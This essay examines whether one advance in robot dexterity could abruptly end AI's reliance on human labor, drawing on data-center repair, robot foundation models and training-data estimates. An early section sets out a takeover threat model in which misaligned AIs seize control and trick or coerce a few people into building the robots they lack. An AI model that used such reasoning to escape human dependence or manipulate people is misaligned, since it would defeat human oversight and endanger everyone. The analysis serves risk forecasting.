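# Would One Advance in Robot Dexterity End AI's Dependence on Human Labor Abruptly?

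## The argument and the terms it uses

AI systems run on machines that people build, power and repair. Their chips sit in data centers, large buildings full of servers, which depend on power stations, chip factories and mines. Software already manages much of this infrastructure, and AI is taking over a growing share of the related office work, but people still do a great deal of the physical work. One view is that machines will take over the physical work gradually, as they have for two centuries. Another is that most of the remaining work requires the same ability, handling objects skillfully in places that weren't designed for machines, so a single advance in robotics could end AI's need for human labor rather suddenly.

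A data center's software can run itself, spreading the load, moving jobs away from failing servers and detecting faults in its own network. But when a network link starts to drop in and out, a technician has to repair it. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe how this works in Microsoft's data centers. The software issues a ticket with the fault and its location, and a technician walks to the rack. The technician pulls out the transceiver (the plug that joins an optical cable to the switch), waits a few seconds and pushes it back in, which works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the cable, which may have eight or more separate fibers to inspect. If that doesn't work, the technician replaces the transceiver, then lays a new cable along the trunks beside and above the racks,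 and finally replaces the switch or network card. Most repairs take days, though urgent ones take hours.

Beyond the network, people have to repair the cooling pumps and mine the copper ore for the wiring. The software can order a pump and book the repair, but it cannot install the pump.

Robots already do a little of this work. Hong and colleagues built a gripper that slides between crowded cables to reach a transceiver, and a cleaning unit that inspects eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person. When the unit cannot confirm that a part is clean, it calls for a human. Hong and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a data center that maintains itself entirely was "many years away". Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) lists robots in working data centers, but they mostly patrol, take sensor readings and help staff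 remotely rather than make repairs.

### Self-sufficient AI

In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, introduced the term "self-sufficient AI population" for AI systems that no longer depend on human labor. The population includes the AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died.

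To meet this demanding standard, the AIs would have to keep the power on, replace whatever wears out, and grow. For a while they could grow by making their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. When those gains run out, they would need robots to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings to house the chips and power stations to run them. The machines must also actually do this work, not just be capable of it. If an AI could run every power station but people still run them, the AI is not self-sufficient.

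Cotra is interested in AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems whose goals conflict with people's might seize control. An AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to fix its power supply would also kill itself, so AIs would have to become self-sufficient before causing human extinction, though not before taking over. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly hold power while people still did key physical jobs for them, and could trick or force some people into building the machines they lacked.

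So dependence on people is at best a partial safeguard, and its strength presumably depends on how many people the AIs need. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions. She argued that once the number is down to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. The speed of the decline therefore matters as well as its date. Governments and companies can watch a slow decline and react to it, but an abrupt one would leave them little time.

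The period in question begins around the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence), AI that can do the cognitive work people do, including all remote work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Cotra expected AI to beat the best human experts at all remote work, probably by the early 2030s. Such AIs could then use human labor to build robots. Cotra imagined that within a year or two the robots might be running the chip factories, doing the repairs and gathering the raw materials, though she was quite unsure how hard this would be.

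### Weakest links

A weakest link is a task that the whole process cannot do without, so that failure there stops everything. Suppose that adding servers to a data center takes three tasks, and that each week there are enough chips for 100 servers, enough power for 80 and enough cabling work for 5. Output equals the smallest of the three:

min(100, 80, 5) = 5

Doubling the supply of chips leaves output at 5. Raising the cabling from 5 to 50 raises output tenfold, to 50, but raising it to 1,000 raises output only to 80, because power then limits output.

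Now suppose that machines make the chips, while people maintain the power station and lay the cables. Without people, output is min(100, 0, 0) = 0. A robot that can maintain only the power station gives min(100, 80, 0), which is still zero. But if one missing capability kept machines from doing both jobs, a robot with that capability could do both, and output without people would jump from zero to, say, min(100, 80, 50) = 50. A shared bottleneck is a single missing capability that holds back many tasks at once. If the two jobs needed different inventions, output without people would stay at zero until the later one arrived.

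Real production is less rigid than a strict minimum because firms keep stocks and find substitutes. Economists' growth models allow for this flexibility to varying degrees. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses one such model, by Jones and Tonetti, in which a long tail of tasks that are slow to automate holds back growth.

### Dexterity and the places where people use it

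There is a long-standing reason to expect manual jobs such as cabling to outlast more prestigious ones. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. The usual explanation of this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, is that perception and movement evolved over many millions of years, while abstract reasoning evolved only recently.

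Moravec concluded in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that computers might soon handle most information work while people still did construction, repair, cleaning and transport. He also thought engineers could already build mechanical bodies adequate for manual work.

Dexterity is skill in handling objects, which includes grasping, moving, fitting and feeling them. It differs from strength and balance. A robot may dance well and still crush what it picks up, because dancing does not require judging precisely how hard to squeeze. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that a Google DeepMind system used a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom (separate ways the joints can move) to tie knots and seal a ziplock bag. Parada describes human-level dexterity as something the company is still working toward.

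A robot's setting matters as much as its dexterity. An unstructured setting is one that nobody arranged for machines, where objects, positions and conditions vary. Rivière and Denain (2026) give examples from both ends of the range in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, picks and stows items as different as books and bags of candy in a zone that the company keeps free of people. A construction site changes constantly, and its builders cannot lay it out to suit a robot. Data centers fall in between. Their racks stand in neat rows, but Hong and colleagues had the most difficulty with the variety of parts and the density of the cabling.

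People can easily overrate a robot from a video, partly because the robot may be teleoperated, meaning that a person is controlling it from a distance. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024) describes an event where Tesla's humanoid robots mixed drinks and chatted with guests. Reporters later found that Tesla workers nearby had been operating them. Teleoperation lets a worker do the job from somewhere else, but it doesn't make AI less dependent on that worker unless an AI takes over the controls.

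### Robot foundation models

Engineers used to program robots for each specific job. In July 2026 Parada still described most robots as either pre-programmed or teleoperated for narrow, repetitive sequences. A robot foundation model is meant to be more general. It is one large neural network that learns to control movement from many tasks, and often from many robots.

The common type is the vision-language-action model. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, describes the basic design as a vision-language model, which relates pictures to words, joined to a decoder that produces actions. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing these models, sets out the cycle formally. At each step *t* the model receives an observation with three parts:

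- images from one or more cameras
- an instruction in ordinary language, such as "plug the blue cable into port four"
- the state of the robot's own body, for instance the positions of its joints

The model outputs a short sequence of actions, (aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁), where *h* is the number of actions. Each action is a set of numbers that gives, for example, where the gripper should go and at what angle. The robot's ordinary control system works out the joint movements that will put it there. Then the cycle repeats with new images, so if the cable has slipped, the next actions can correct for it.

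Nobody writes rules about cables in this process. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a smaller model that runs on the robot itself, was trained on images, text, and records of robots' sensor readings and actions. In principle, changing the job means changing the instruction. But according to Rivière and Denain, developers still give a model extra training on the particular task to get the best results on harder jobs, and Google DeepMind lists tasks unlike the training data among its model's known weaknesses. How well one model can handle many jobs depends on transfer, meaning better performance on one task because of training on others.

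### The four premises

With these terms the argument is short. Assume that AGI exists, so that machines can already do the remote work.

1. Most of the tasks that still need people are manual.
2. Machines cannot do these tasks because they lack the same capability, dexterity in unstructured settings.
3. One advance in robotics would supply that capability.
4. Little else would then keep people in the process.

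Therefore AI's dependence on human labor would end abruptly.

The fourth premise requires that the residue, the tasks that still need people after the advance, be small or easy to deal with, and that task-specific lags be short. A task-specific lag is the time between the arrival of a general capability and the automation of a particular task. It includes the time to build the robots, get them to the mine or the power station and make them reliable there.

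"Abruptly" means that there is a sharp threshold, with only a short time between machines doing most of the needed tasks and doing all of them. It doesn't specify a date, so dependence could last another fifty years and still end abruptly. Dependence could also start shrinking tomorrow but take decades to disappear, which would be a gradual end.

Neither Cotra nor Bayesian Investor lays the argument out in these steps, though each supplies much of it. Cotra expects general-purpose robotics to take over the harder physical tasks broadly rather than one at a time. Bayesian Investor expects robots that match a typical worker around the end of this decade, after which human labor would mostly stop being the bottleneck on growth. The argument's conclusion is that AI's dependence on human labor would end abruptly, but Cotra is less committed to this. She expects a period in which people still do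 odd jobs throughout the industry and it is unclear how replaceable they are.

Critics of the first premise doubt that hands are what is missing. For example, Rivière and Denain report, without endorsing it, the view that manufacturers have already divided factory work between specialized machines and people who do the thinking, leaving few bottlenecks that better robot hands would remove.

Other critics accept that the work is manual but deny the second premise, because they think "dexterity" covers many different skills. Lee thinks jobs such as connecting fibers in a crawl space and felling a tree will continue to need people. Both are done by hand, but a robot that could connect the fibers might be no use for felling a tree.

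The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejects the third premise, at least for the machines that companies are now building. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that the money going into training today's humanoid robots will not make them dexterous. A milder critic might say that robots need two advances, better control and better hands. Even the optimists disagree about which is lacking. Cotra leans toward control, while Bayesian Investor thinks the main obstacle is ordinary hardware engineering.

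Lee mainly disputes the fourth premise. He would expect 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities and 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. He also doubts that workers supply only dexterity. In a chip factory, keeping the machines running depends heavily on knowledge that nobody has written down.

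## The case that one advance in robotics would remove many bottlenecks at once

People who expect one advance to remove many bottlenecks disagree about what that advance would be. Some think the missing capability is dexterity, which robotics could supply whether or not AGI has arrived. Others think it is general intelligence, and that an AI with enough of it would learn to work a robot arm much as AI has learned to write code. The two views lead to different predictions.

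### The dexterity version

The main argument that one advance in dexterity would remove many bottlenecks is an analogy with the way computers took over cognitive tasks. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, the moderator, Clara Collier, asked how anyone would automate the thousands of suppliers behind a chip factory, when automating many of them would bring little profit. Cotra answered that people had automated the easier cognitive tasks separately, writing down the algorithm for arithmetic and building special programs for chess and certain kinds of search. Coding, conversation, essay writing and answering history questions came later, "all in a mush around the same time", because companies trained models on a very broad range of material.

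Cotra expects physical tasks to follow a similar course. Engineers automated some of them in the 1700s and 1800s and others in the 1950s, using machines built for each task. Self-driving cars handle more variety than factory robots, but they can only drive, and they often contain special-purpose parts such as a route planner. Cotra thinks that by the time AI is mining ore, building power stations and repairing robots, it will have to be using general-purpose robots.

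This would answer Collier's question about small suppliers. Suppose a valve factory employs three people to pack valves into crates. Designing a machine for that job would cost more than it saved, so nobody does it. A general-purpose robot would need no special design, and the factory could buy the same model as ten thousand other firms with three packers each. Understanding AI (2026), Lee's newsletter, points out that conventional automation has already taken over most of the tasks that justify a large effort to automate a single task. People still do much of the remaining work because each job is too small or too variable, and a general-purpose robot would remove that obstacle for all of these jobs at about the same time.

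In the January post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guessed that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In the debate, she said that for the ten-year figure she had assumed that companies would automate the physical and software sides of the industry in parallel and that AI would become much more intelligent overall. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%.

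Cotra's forecast is only about the date. She expects earlier AI systems to automate much of the industry before the last capabilities arrive. The final advance would then remove the remaining human work, which might be a fairly small share of what people do today.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, has a different argument for the dexterity version. In July 2026 McCluskey compared his own growth forecasts with those of the economist Chad Jones, whose model has the long tail of slow-to-automate tasks. Jones uses a century of data, in which machines take over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate the share still left to people after *t* years is

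0.98ᵗ

which is about a half after 34 years and a tenth after 114 years. It never reaches zero, and since the tasks are weak links, the last tenth goes on holding back the rest. Even in Jones's fastest scenario, economic growth reaches only 13% a year by 2040. McCluskey expects at least 30%.

McCluskey objects that the 2% figure comes from a century of machines that mostly did one job each. McCluskey thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago to general-purpose learning, in which training on one task helps with others. Jones's data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. A robot that could do general labor as well as a typical person would bring the remaining share close to zero in one step, whatever the rate had been before. McCluskey expects that robot around 2030, while Jones's figures imply the 2040s or later. McCluskey thinks this difference in timing explains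 nearly all of their disagreement about growth.

That seems a fair account of where they disagree, but it doesn't show that McCluskey is right about the date. McCluskey relies a good deal on METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and simply asserts that the trend carries over from cognitive tasks to physical ones. McCluskey also assumes that robots will match people across general labor all at once. If robots matched people at packing in 2030 but at rewiring old buildings only in 2045, there would still be a long tail of tasks that depended on human labor in the years between.

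Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that manipulation (the handling of objects) is the core unsolved problem in robotics and "unlocks 90% plus of the value". His company is trying to solve that problem, so he has an interest in the estimate. The figure also refers to value, whereas AI's dependence on people is determined by which tasks robots still can't do. If the other 10% included climbing pylons to repair power lines, AI would still need people for that work.

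Gervet wants robotics companies to build skills for tasks that take five or ten minutes and expects general AI companies to solve the planning of longer jobs, so he doesn't claim that dexterity is enough on its own. According to the newsletter, the work probably doesn't divide so cleanly, because people often learn something halfway through a job that changes the plan. A technician who opens a pump to replace a seal, for example, may find that the shaft is bent. If a robot's physical skills and planning have to adapt to each other like this, the missing capability looks more like intelligence than dexterity.

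### The intelligence version

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes this case most directly. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues roughly as follows:

1. AGI can do every remote job at a competitive cost.
2. Remote jobs are so varied that doing all of them takes real-time control, spatial reasoning, prediction of how objects will behave, and continual learning. Binder's examples are mechanical engineering and animation.
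3. Operating a robot takes the same abilities.
4. Suitable machines exist or would be fairly easy to build, since people already do skilled work through remotely controlled ones.
5. Therefore AGI could learn to do physical work.

Binder adds that the training methods behind language models already work for manipulation, and that robots trained on recordings of human operators can fold laundry and assemble boxes. He also expects companies to build more general-purpose robots once AI can operate them. Such a robot is a poor investment while only a person can operate it well, because that person might as well do the job directly.

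Step 3 is probably the weakest. An animator can spend an hour on a one-second movement and undo any mistakes, but a robot screwing a pipe into a fitting has to notice immediately when the thread slips, and it can't undo a stripped thread. Some people operate submersibles and robots remotely for a living. If "every remote job" includes theirs, AGI can operate robots by definition, but it may arrive later than forecasters expect because no AI would qualify as AGI until it could do those jobs. If AGI only means AI that can do office work, it may come sooner, but step 3 is then a guess that needs further argument.

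Cotra reaches a similar conclusion through AI that improves AI. In a later 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she defined three milestones for any sector of the economy, by asking what would happen if its people or its AIs disappeared:

- **Adequacy:** without people, output falls by less than 100%. The machines can at least limp along.
- **Parity:** losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the people would.
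- **Supremacy:** removing the people would raise output, because they cost more to work with than they contribute.

Cotra wrote that no major sector had ever reached adequacy. If people stopped farming, for example, the tractors would stand still. She then applied the milestones to AI research and then to AI production, meaning the whole chain of power stations, chip factories and equipment makers. She expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it hadn't already, then parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could probably learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making semiconductors, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. AI production would then pass the same three milestones, which would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

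Self-sufficient AI corresponds roughly to adequacy in AI production. Reaching adequacy is always abrupt in one sense, because output without people goes from zero to some positive amount. But that amount might be tiny, and a handful of robots keeping one power station running would be far from replacing the industry.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that fast progress in AI research need not mean fast progress in robotics. An automated researcher can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but has to test a better robot algorithm on physical robots, which is slow and expensive. A reader replied in the comments that a sufficiently intelligent AI could pilot the robots without first doing research on robot algorithms, since people learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within hours. If it couldn't, the reader argued, there hadn't really been an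 intelligence explosion. The reply is good, but it relies on the strict reading of AGI, so it leaves open when such an AI would arrive.

Binder also responds to the objection that a few tasks will resist automation. If people must still do one task in 20, he argues, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labor runs short. By then, he thinks, engineers will probably have automated the rest. This argument works for growth but is much weaker as a case against dependence, because AI would still need people throughout. Growing 20-fold takes a little over four doublings. Binder estimates that each doubling would take one to two years once the economy is fully automated, so people could remain indispensable for another four to nine years.

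If the decisive advance is in dexterity itself, AGI might arrive first and depend on technicians for years while robotics catches up, or robots might learn to do the technicians' work before AI can do the engineers'. If the decisive advance is in AI generally, robot skill would arrive with AGI or soon after it, removing the cognitive and manual bottlenecks together. Progress in robot hands would then be the wrong thing to track for an early warning.

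So far, AI has advanced much further in cognitive skill than in manual skill. Binder notes that AI has produced original proofs on long-standing problems in mathematics, while a robot demonstration that impressed experts in late 2025 succeeded at simple household tasks about half the time. This is some evidence against the intelligence version, since mathematical ability evidently didn't bring much dexterity. It isn't decisive, because Binder doesn't think current systems are close to AGI. The intelligence version therefore relies on a prediction about future systems, whereas Cotra's analogy is at least based on something that has already happened with language.

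### From language to movement

Cotra's analogy holds only if the things that made language models general are also available for robots. One of them, the training method, is available. A company trains a language model by having it predict what comes next in a text and adjusting the network to reduce the error. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the equivalent for robots, in which the model predicts the robot's next actions from some point in a recorded task and the developers adjust the network in the same way. A recording of any task can in principle help train a robot, just as a text on any subject can help train a language model.

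Language models could learn from text that people had already written, mostly for their own purposes, but nobody has kept a comparable record of how hard people push when they plug in a cable. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the internet, and Potter cites an estimate that around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist.

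The traditional way to make such records is to have people teleoperate robots. The data closely match what the robot can do, but every hour of recording requires both a robot and a person to operate it. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes the recordings worse for tasks that need dexterity.

In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the shortage of robot training data. He started from an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest robot data set reported by August 2025 held about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in just under a year. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

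Goldberg considered two shortcuts, simulation and internet video, and thought neither was reliable for handling objects. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly. But manipulation depends on friction, small deformations and changing points of contact, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact finger movements from flat images is extremely difficult.

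He accepted that general-purpose robots will eventually come. To get there, he recommended using conventional engineering to help put robots to work on narrow jobs, where they can collect data. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years of sorting parcels, and its robots have since moved on to stacking them. If robotics develops this way, from one skill to a similar one, the skills won't arrive together in the way the analogy predicts.

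Goldberg also moderated a 2025 debate on whether data will solve robotics, which MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarizes. Aude Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real-world data are scarce and the tasks vary endlessly. Russ Tedrake, on the other side, described a robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team collected demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from its mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand. Tedrake saw this as the same effect scale had in language and vision, though he said solving robotics may take decades.

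#### Collecting more data

The simplest reply to Goldberg is that training data for robots could be collected faster. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* takes as its baseline the roughly 10,000 hours of data that the company Physical Intelligence collected in a year for its first foundation model, and suggests speeding this up with larger robot fleets and simulation.

A much bolder reply came three months after Goldberg's editorial, when the robotics startup Generalist declared in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that lack of data no longer held robotics back. It had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 a week. By April 2026 it had half a million hours, collected with cheap devices that people wore during ordinary activities. The company used no robot data for the main training, then about one hour of it for each task it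 wanted the robot to master.

Larger companies have followed. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company has a million hours of human demonstrations and has released a tenth of them. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours within two years, from as many as 600,000 people, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the news site Huxiu. The article describes a seamstress who earns an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera on her head while she sews.

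The table converts these figures into years of continuous recording, to compare them with Goldberg's 100,000.

| Collection | Hours | Years | Share of 100,000 years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robot data set, August 2025 | about 9,000 | 1 | 0.001% | Goldberg |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | 0.03% | Generalist |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | 0.06% | Generalist |
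| NVIDIA, November 2026 | 1 million | 114 | 0.1% | O’Shei |
| JD.com, planned for 2028 | 10 million | 1,140 | 1% | 易 |

By this measure, the gap shrank from 100,000-fold to less than 1,000-fold in 15 months. If JD.com meets its target, the gap will be less than 100-fold. That may be closer than it sounds, because GPT-3 was already fairly general and was trained on only about a hundredth as much text as the biggest models are now.

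But the hour counts make the newer collections look better than they are. Goldberg counted video paired with a robot's own movements, while the later figures are mostly for recordings of people. Many of the hours are also repetitive. 彭 (2026), in *机器人低质数据泛滥*, reports that one company bought a million hours of data and could use only 10% to 20% of them, which the chairman of a Chinese data supplier confirmed.

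Recordings of people help train robots. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. The error in predicting hand movements fell by about the same amount each time the data doubled, and models with lower error also did better on real robots. *HumanScale* (2026) compared equal amounts of human video and robot data, up to 5,000 hours, and found that human video was the better starting point for training, though it describes this result as preliminary.

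It is less clear that recordings of people teach robots to use their fingers. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) increased the amount of human video a hundredfold while keeping the amount of robot data constant. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, the error in predicting wrist movement fell by about 20%, but the error for the fingertips did not fall consistently. Yuan and colleagues suspect that human and robot hands differ too much, and that software that tracks fingers in video makes too many mistakes.

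This is a problem for the dexterity version, since dexterity depends largely on the fingers. The whole collection came to less than 2,000 hours, under a tenth of what Zheng and colleagues used, so finger control might still improve with more data. But ordinary video doesn't record force or touch, no matter how many hours are collected. Some collectors now add gloves with touch sensors, which would address the problem more directly.

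#### Needing less data

Another reply is that computers could generate the practice. Understanding AI reports that the robot maker Figure used simulation to teach its robots to walk, and said it got years of demonstrations in a few hours. Goldberg argues that this doesn't work for handling objects.

More capable AI might weaken that objection, because building simulations is programming work. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, describes research in which coding agents set up simulated tasks, such as dropping a syringe into a disposal box, and write the rules for scoring the robot's attempts, so no person has to demonstrate the task. O'Shei warns that the robot may learn the quirks of the simulation instead of the friction and sensor noise of real machines, so somebody still has to test it on hardware. But if the method works, progress in coding would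 lead to progress in robotics, much as the intelligence version predicts.

Advocates of the intelligence version can also question whether a robot needs 100,000 years of data. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* recounts a calculation by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models train on. By that measure, a language model's entire training data amount to about one month of a child's seeing, while Goldberg's measure puts them at 100,000 years of reading and viewing. The two differ so much because video contains far more data per hour than text does, though most of the video data is redundant. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the unit, and neither figure shows how much experience a robot needs.

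Children show that a few years can be enough for a good learner, though evolution gave them a head start. Cotra's sequence depends on AI research producing learners about that good, which would make the shortage of robot data matter much less. Otherwise, robotics will have to rely on the data collectors, and the finger results suggest that they may be collecting the wrong data.

The analogy with language suggests that even with enough data, progress would be slower than a single jump. Generalist found that more training improved all 16 sets of tasks it measured, as we would expect if they shared a bottleneck. But tasks that improve together don't all become reliable at the same time. The company's April model succeeded 99% of the time on several tasks and fell short on others, and Generalist expects each new model to master more tasks.

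Generalist compares this to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which made language models good enough to write advertising copy in 2020. Binder reports that it took until about 2026 for researchers at the leading AI companies to largely stop writing their own code. Cotra's "mush" therefore lasted about six years, which is extremely fast compared with Jones's 2% a year, but long enough for people to notice.

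## The case that the remaining manual tasks are too different

Language models learned to write essays and code at about the same time, partly because both are text. Manual tasks such as felling a tree and joining optical fibers have much less in common. In his debate with Cotra, Lee gave a median forecast of 50 years for self-sufficient AI and a 10% to 20% chance that it never arrives. Some of his caution comes from writing about delivery robots and self-driving cars, which spread more slowly than he expected. He also thinks people will stay necessary for many odd jobs across the economy.

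The remaining manual tasks differ in what the hands have to do, where the work is done, what the worker has to know, and whether anyone would pay to automate them. Better robot hands would do much more to overcome some of these obstacles than others.

### What the hands have to do

Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) describes the delicate job of implanting tiny lenses in the brains of mice. Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student, has done it hundreds of times. She first has to clamp the anesthetized mouse's skull in a frame, where an error of a few millimeters ruins the experiment. Beginners can take half an hour on this step. Every skull is slightly different, so she adjusts by sight and feel, and she struggles to explain to trainees how she does it.

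A logger can be off by a few centimeters but has to control much larger forces, in wood that may be wet or rotten. A robot arm that is strong enough for the log may be too heavy and stiff for the mouse.

Jobs also differ in length, and long jobs are harder for a machine that makes occasional mistakes. Suppose a robot gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error. It finishes a 10-step job about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but a 300-step job only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So a robot could be quite good at every movement in a long repair and still rarely complete it.

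However, people are not very good at judging which tasks need different abilities. The roboticist Benjie Holson drew up a set of test tasks he thought current methods couldn't do. He expected that spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, and that turning a sock inside out would require a hand with many fingers. He thought it would take a year or more before robots could do some of them. Nautilus reports that the company Physical Intelligence did all of them within three months, using ordinary cameras and simple pincers.

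This is good evidence that some apparent differences between tasks are superficial. But Holson's tasks were light household work, which is very different from logging or brain surgery. Nathan Lepora, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, told Nautilus that he hadn't yet seen such systems use tools properly, and repair work consists largely of using tools. The startup Medra AI plans to use humanoid robots in laboratories within three years, which Goldberg called science fiction. Medra's founder then said that full human dexterity was probably five to ten years away.

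Tasks that differ in precision, material and length mostly require different skills, which a sufficiently general learner should be able to acquire. But learning couldn't make up for a body that is physically unsuited to a task. Lee raises the related possibility that steel and plastic may never match some abilities of living tissue, such as healing after a cut. Rodney Brooks makes a similar case about the sense of touch.

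### Where the work is

Lee's other examples are about location. If a chip factory needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, and the mine's machines can't do quite everything, somebody has to be at that mine. Somebody else has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, and another person has to crawl under a building to connect it.

Machines could take over almost all of the hours of a job without much reducing the number of people needed. Suppose that machines do 99% of a 40-hour-a-week job at each of 100 mines. The remaining 1% is 24 minutes a week at each mine, or 40 hours in total, which is one person's work. But one person can't be on call at 100 mines, so the mining companies might still need nearly 100 people.

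This probably explains part of the disagreement about how many people AI would need. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might eventually need help from only thousands of people. Lee thought this implausible because the jobs are so spread out, though he didn't know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

Robots would face the same problem, since each mine would need its own robot, which might stand idle for most of the week. But a company can copy a trained model to robots in both Chile and Canada, whereas a technician who has learned the job can't work in both countries at once. Location therefore adds more to the number of robots that AI needs than to the number of skills.

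The variety of tasks also adds to the number of body shapes robots need. A robot that fits into a crawl space may not be able to climb a pole. Lepora regards a humanoid body as just a way to carry hands to where the work is, and suggests that a laboratory could instead hang an arm from the ceiling. Engineers could presumably put the same hand on a climber and a crawler, but even after an advance in dexterity they would still have to design both bodies.

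### What the workers know

Lee asks how long the rest of humanity would need to restart the world's semiconductor factories if everyone who works in the industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. Lee thinks it could well take decades, because thousands of specialists know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings one particular machine needs to avoid a certain fault. This is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it fully.

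The billions of survivors in this story are intelligent and have working hands. If they would still need decades, then a robot with human dexterity would also need something else. The thought experiment therefore challenges the argument more directly than the examples about trees and cables do.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration came close to running the experiment on one product, though nobody has run it on a whole industry. The agency needed more Fogbank, a hazardous warhead material, after it had closed the plant that made it. Many experienced staff had retired, and the agency had kept few records. The Herald reported that the loss of knowledge delayed the refurbishment of the warheads by at least a year and added $69 million to the cost. The agency eventually succeeded in making more, and the new material is at least as good as the old, according to answers published by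 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Fogbank shows that an organization can lose this kind of knowledge and that capable people can rediscover it. But Fogbank was only one material, and the people who worked on it had the rest of a functioning economy to help them. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the results of another.

Chip companies effectively lose some knowledge when they move a manufacturing process to another factory, even if nobody disappears. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that part of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the plant where they learned it. Before the mid-1990s, a new Intel factory could take about a year to match the original plant's yield, the share of chips that work. Intel's engineers found that even the length of a cooling hose could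 have a catastrophic effect. Intel solved the problem by copying everything, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. New factories then matched the original yield from the start.

Intel's engineers could preserve each detail without understanding why it mattered. AI would have a similar advantage, because a copy of a trained system keeps everything the original learned, including things the original couldn't explain. The copy would still have to adjust to machines that differed from those used in training.

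Cotra has two replies to the thought experiment. One is that companies will already have trained AI on the specialists' knowledge, because automating their work is profitable. The other is that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and learn the rest by trial and error.

Weber (2002) found in *Knowledge transfer and the limits to profitability* that chipmakers' inability to transfer knowledge quickly was limiting their profits. That supports Lee's view that the knowledge is hard to move, but the limit on profits also seems to give companies a reason to pay for a system that could capture it. According to *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese site TechNews, Samsung has begun to share data from its manufacturing processes with equipment and parts suppliers in real time, and it intends to develop the data-sharing platform into an AI system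 for running factories with no staff.

Cotra's reply about profit assumes the specialists will still be available while the AI learns. It works for the gradual automation she expects, but less well for small suppliers whose work nobody has recorded.

Learning by trial would fill those gaps, but slowly. A wafer typically spends a couple of months or more in a chip factory, so if a fault shows up only in the finished chip, even a brilliant learner gets just a few attempts a year. Tests on part of the process are much faster. Intel engineers once used test wafers to trace a subtle fault to a typing error within a week, because they had copied everything else so exactly. An AI that chose its experiments well might therefore need years rather than decades, though this is a guess.

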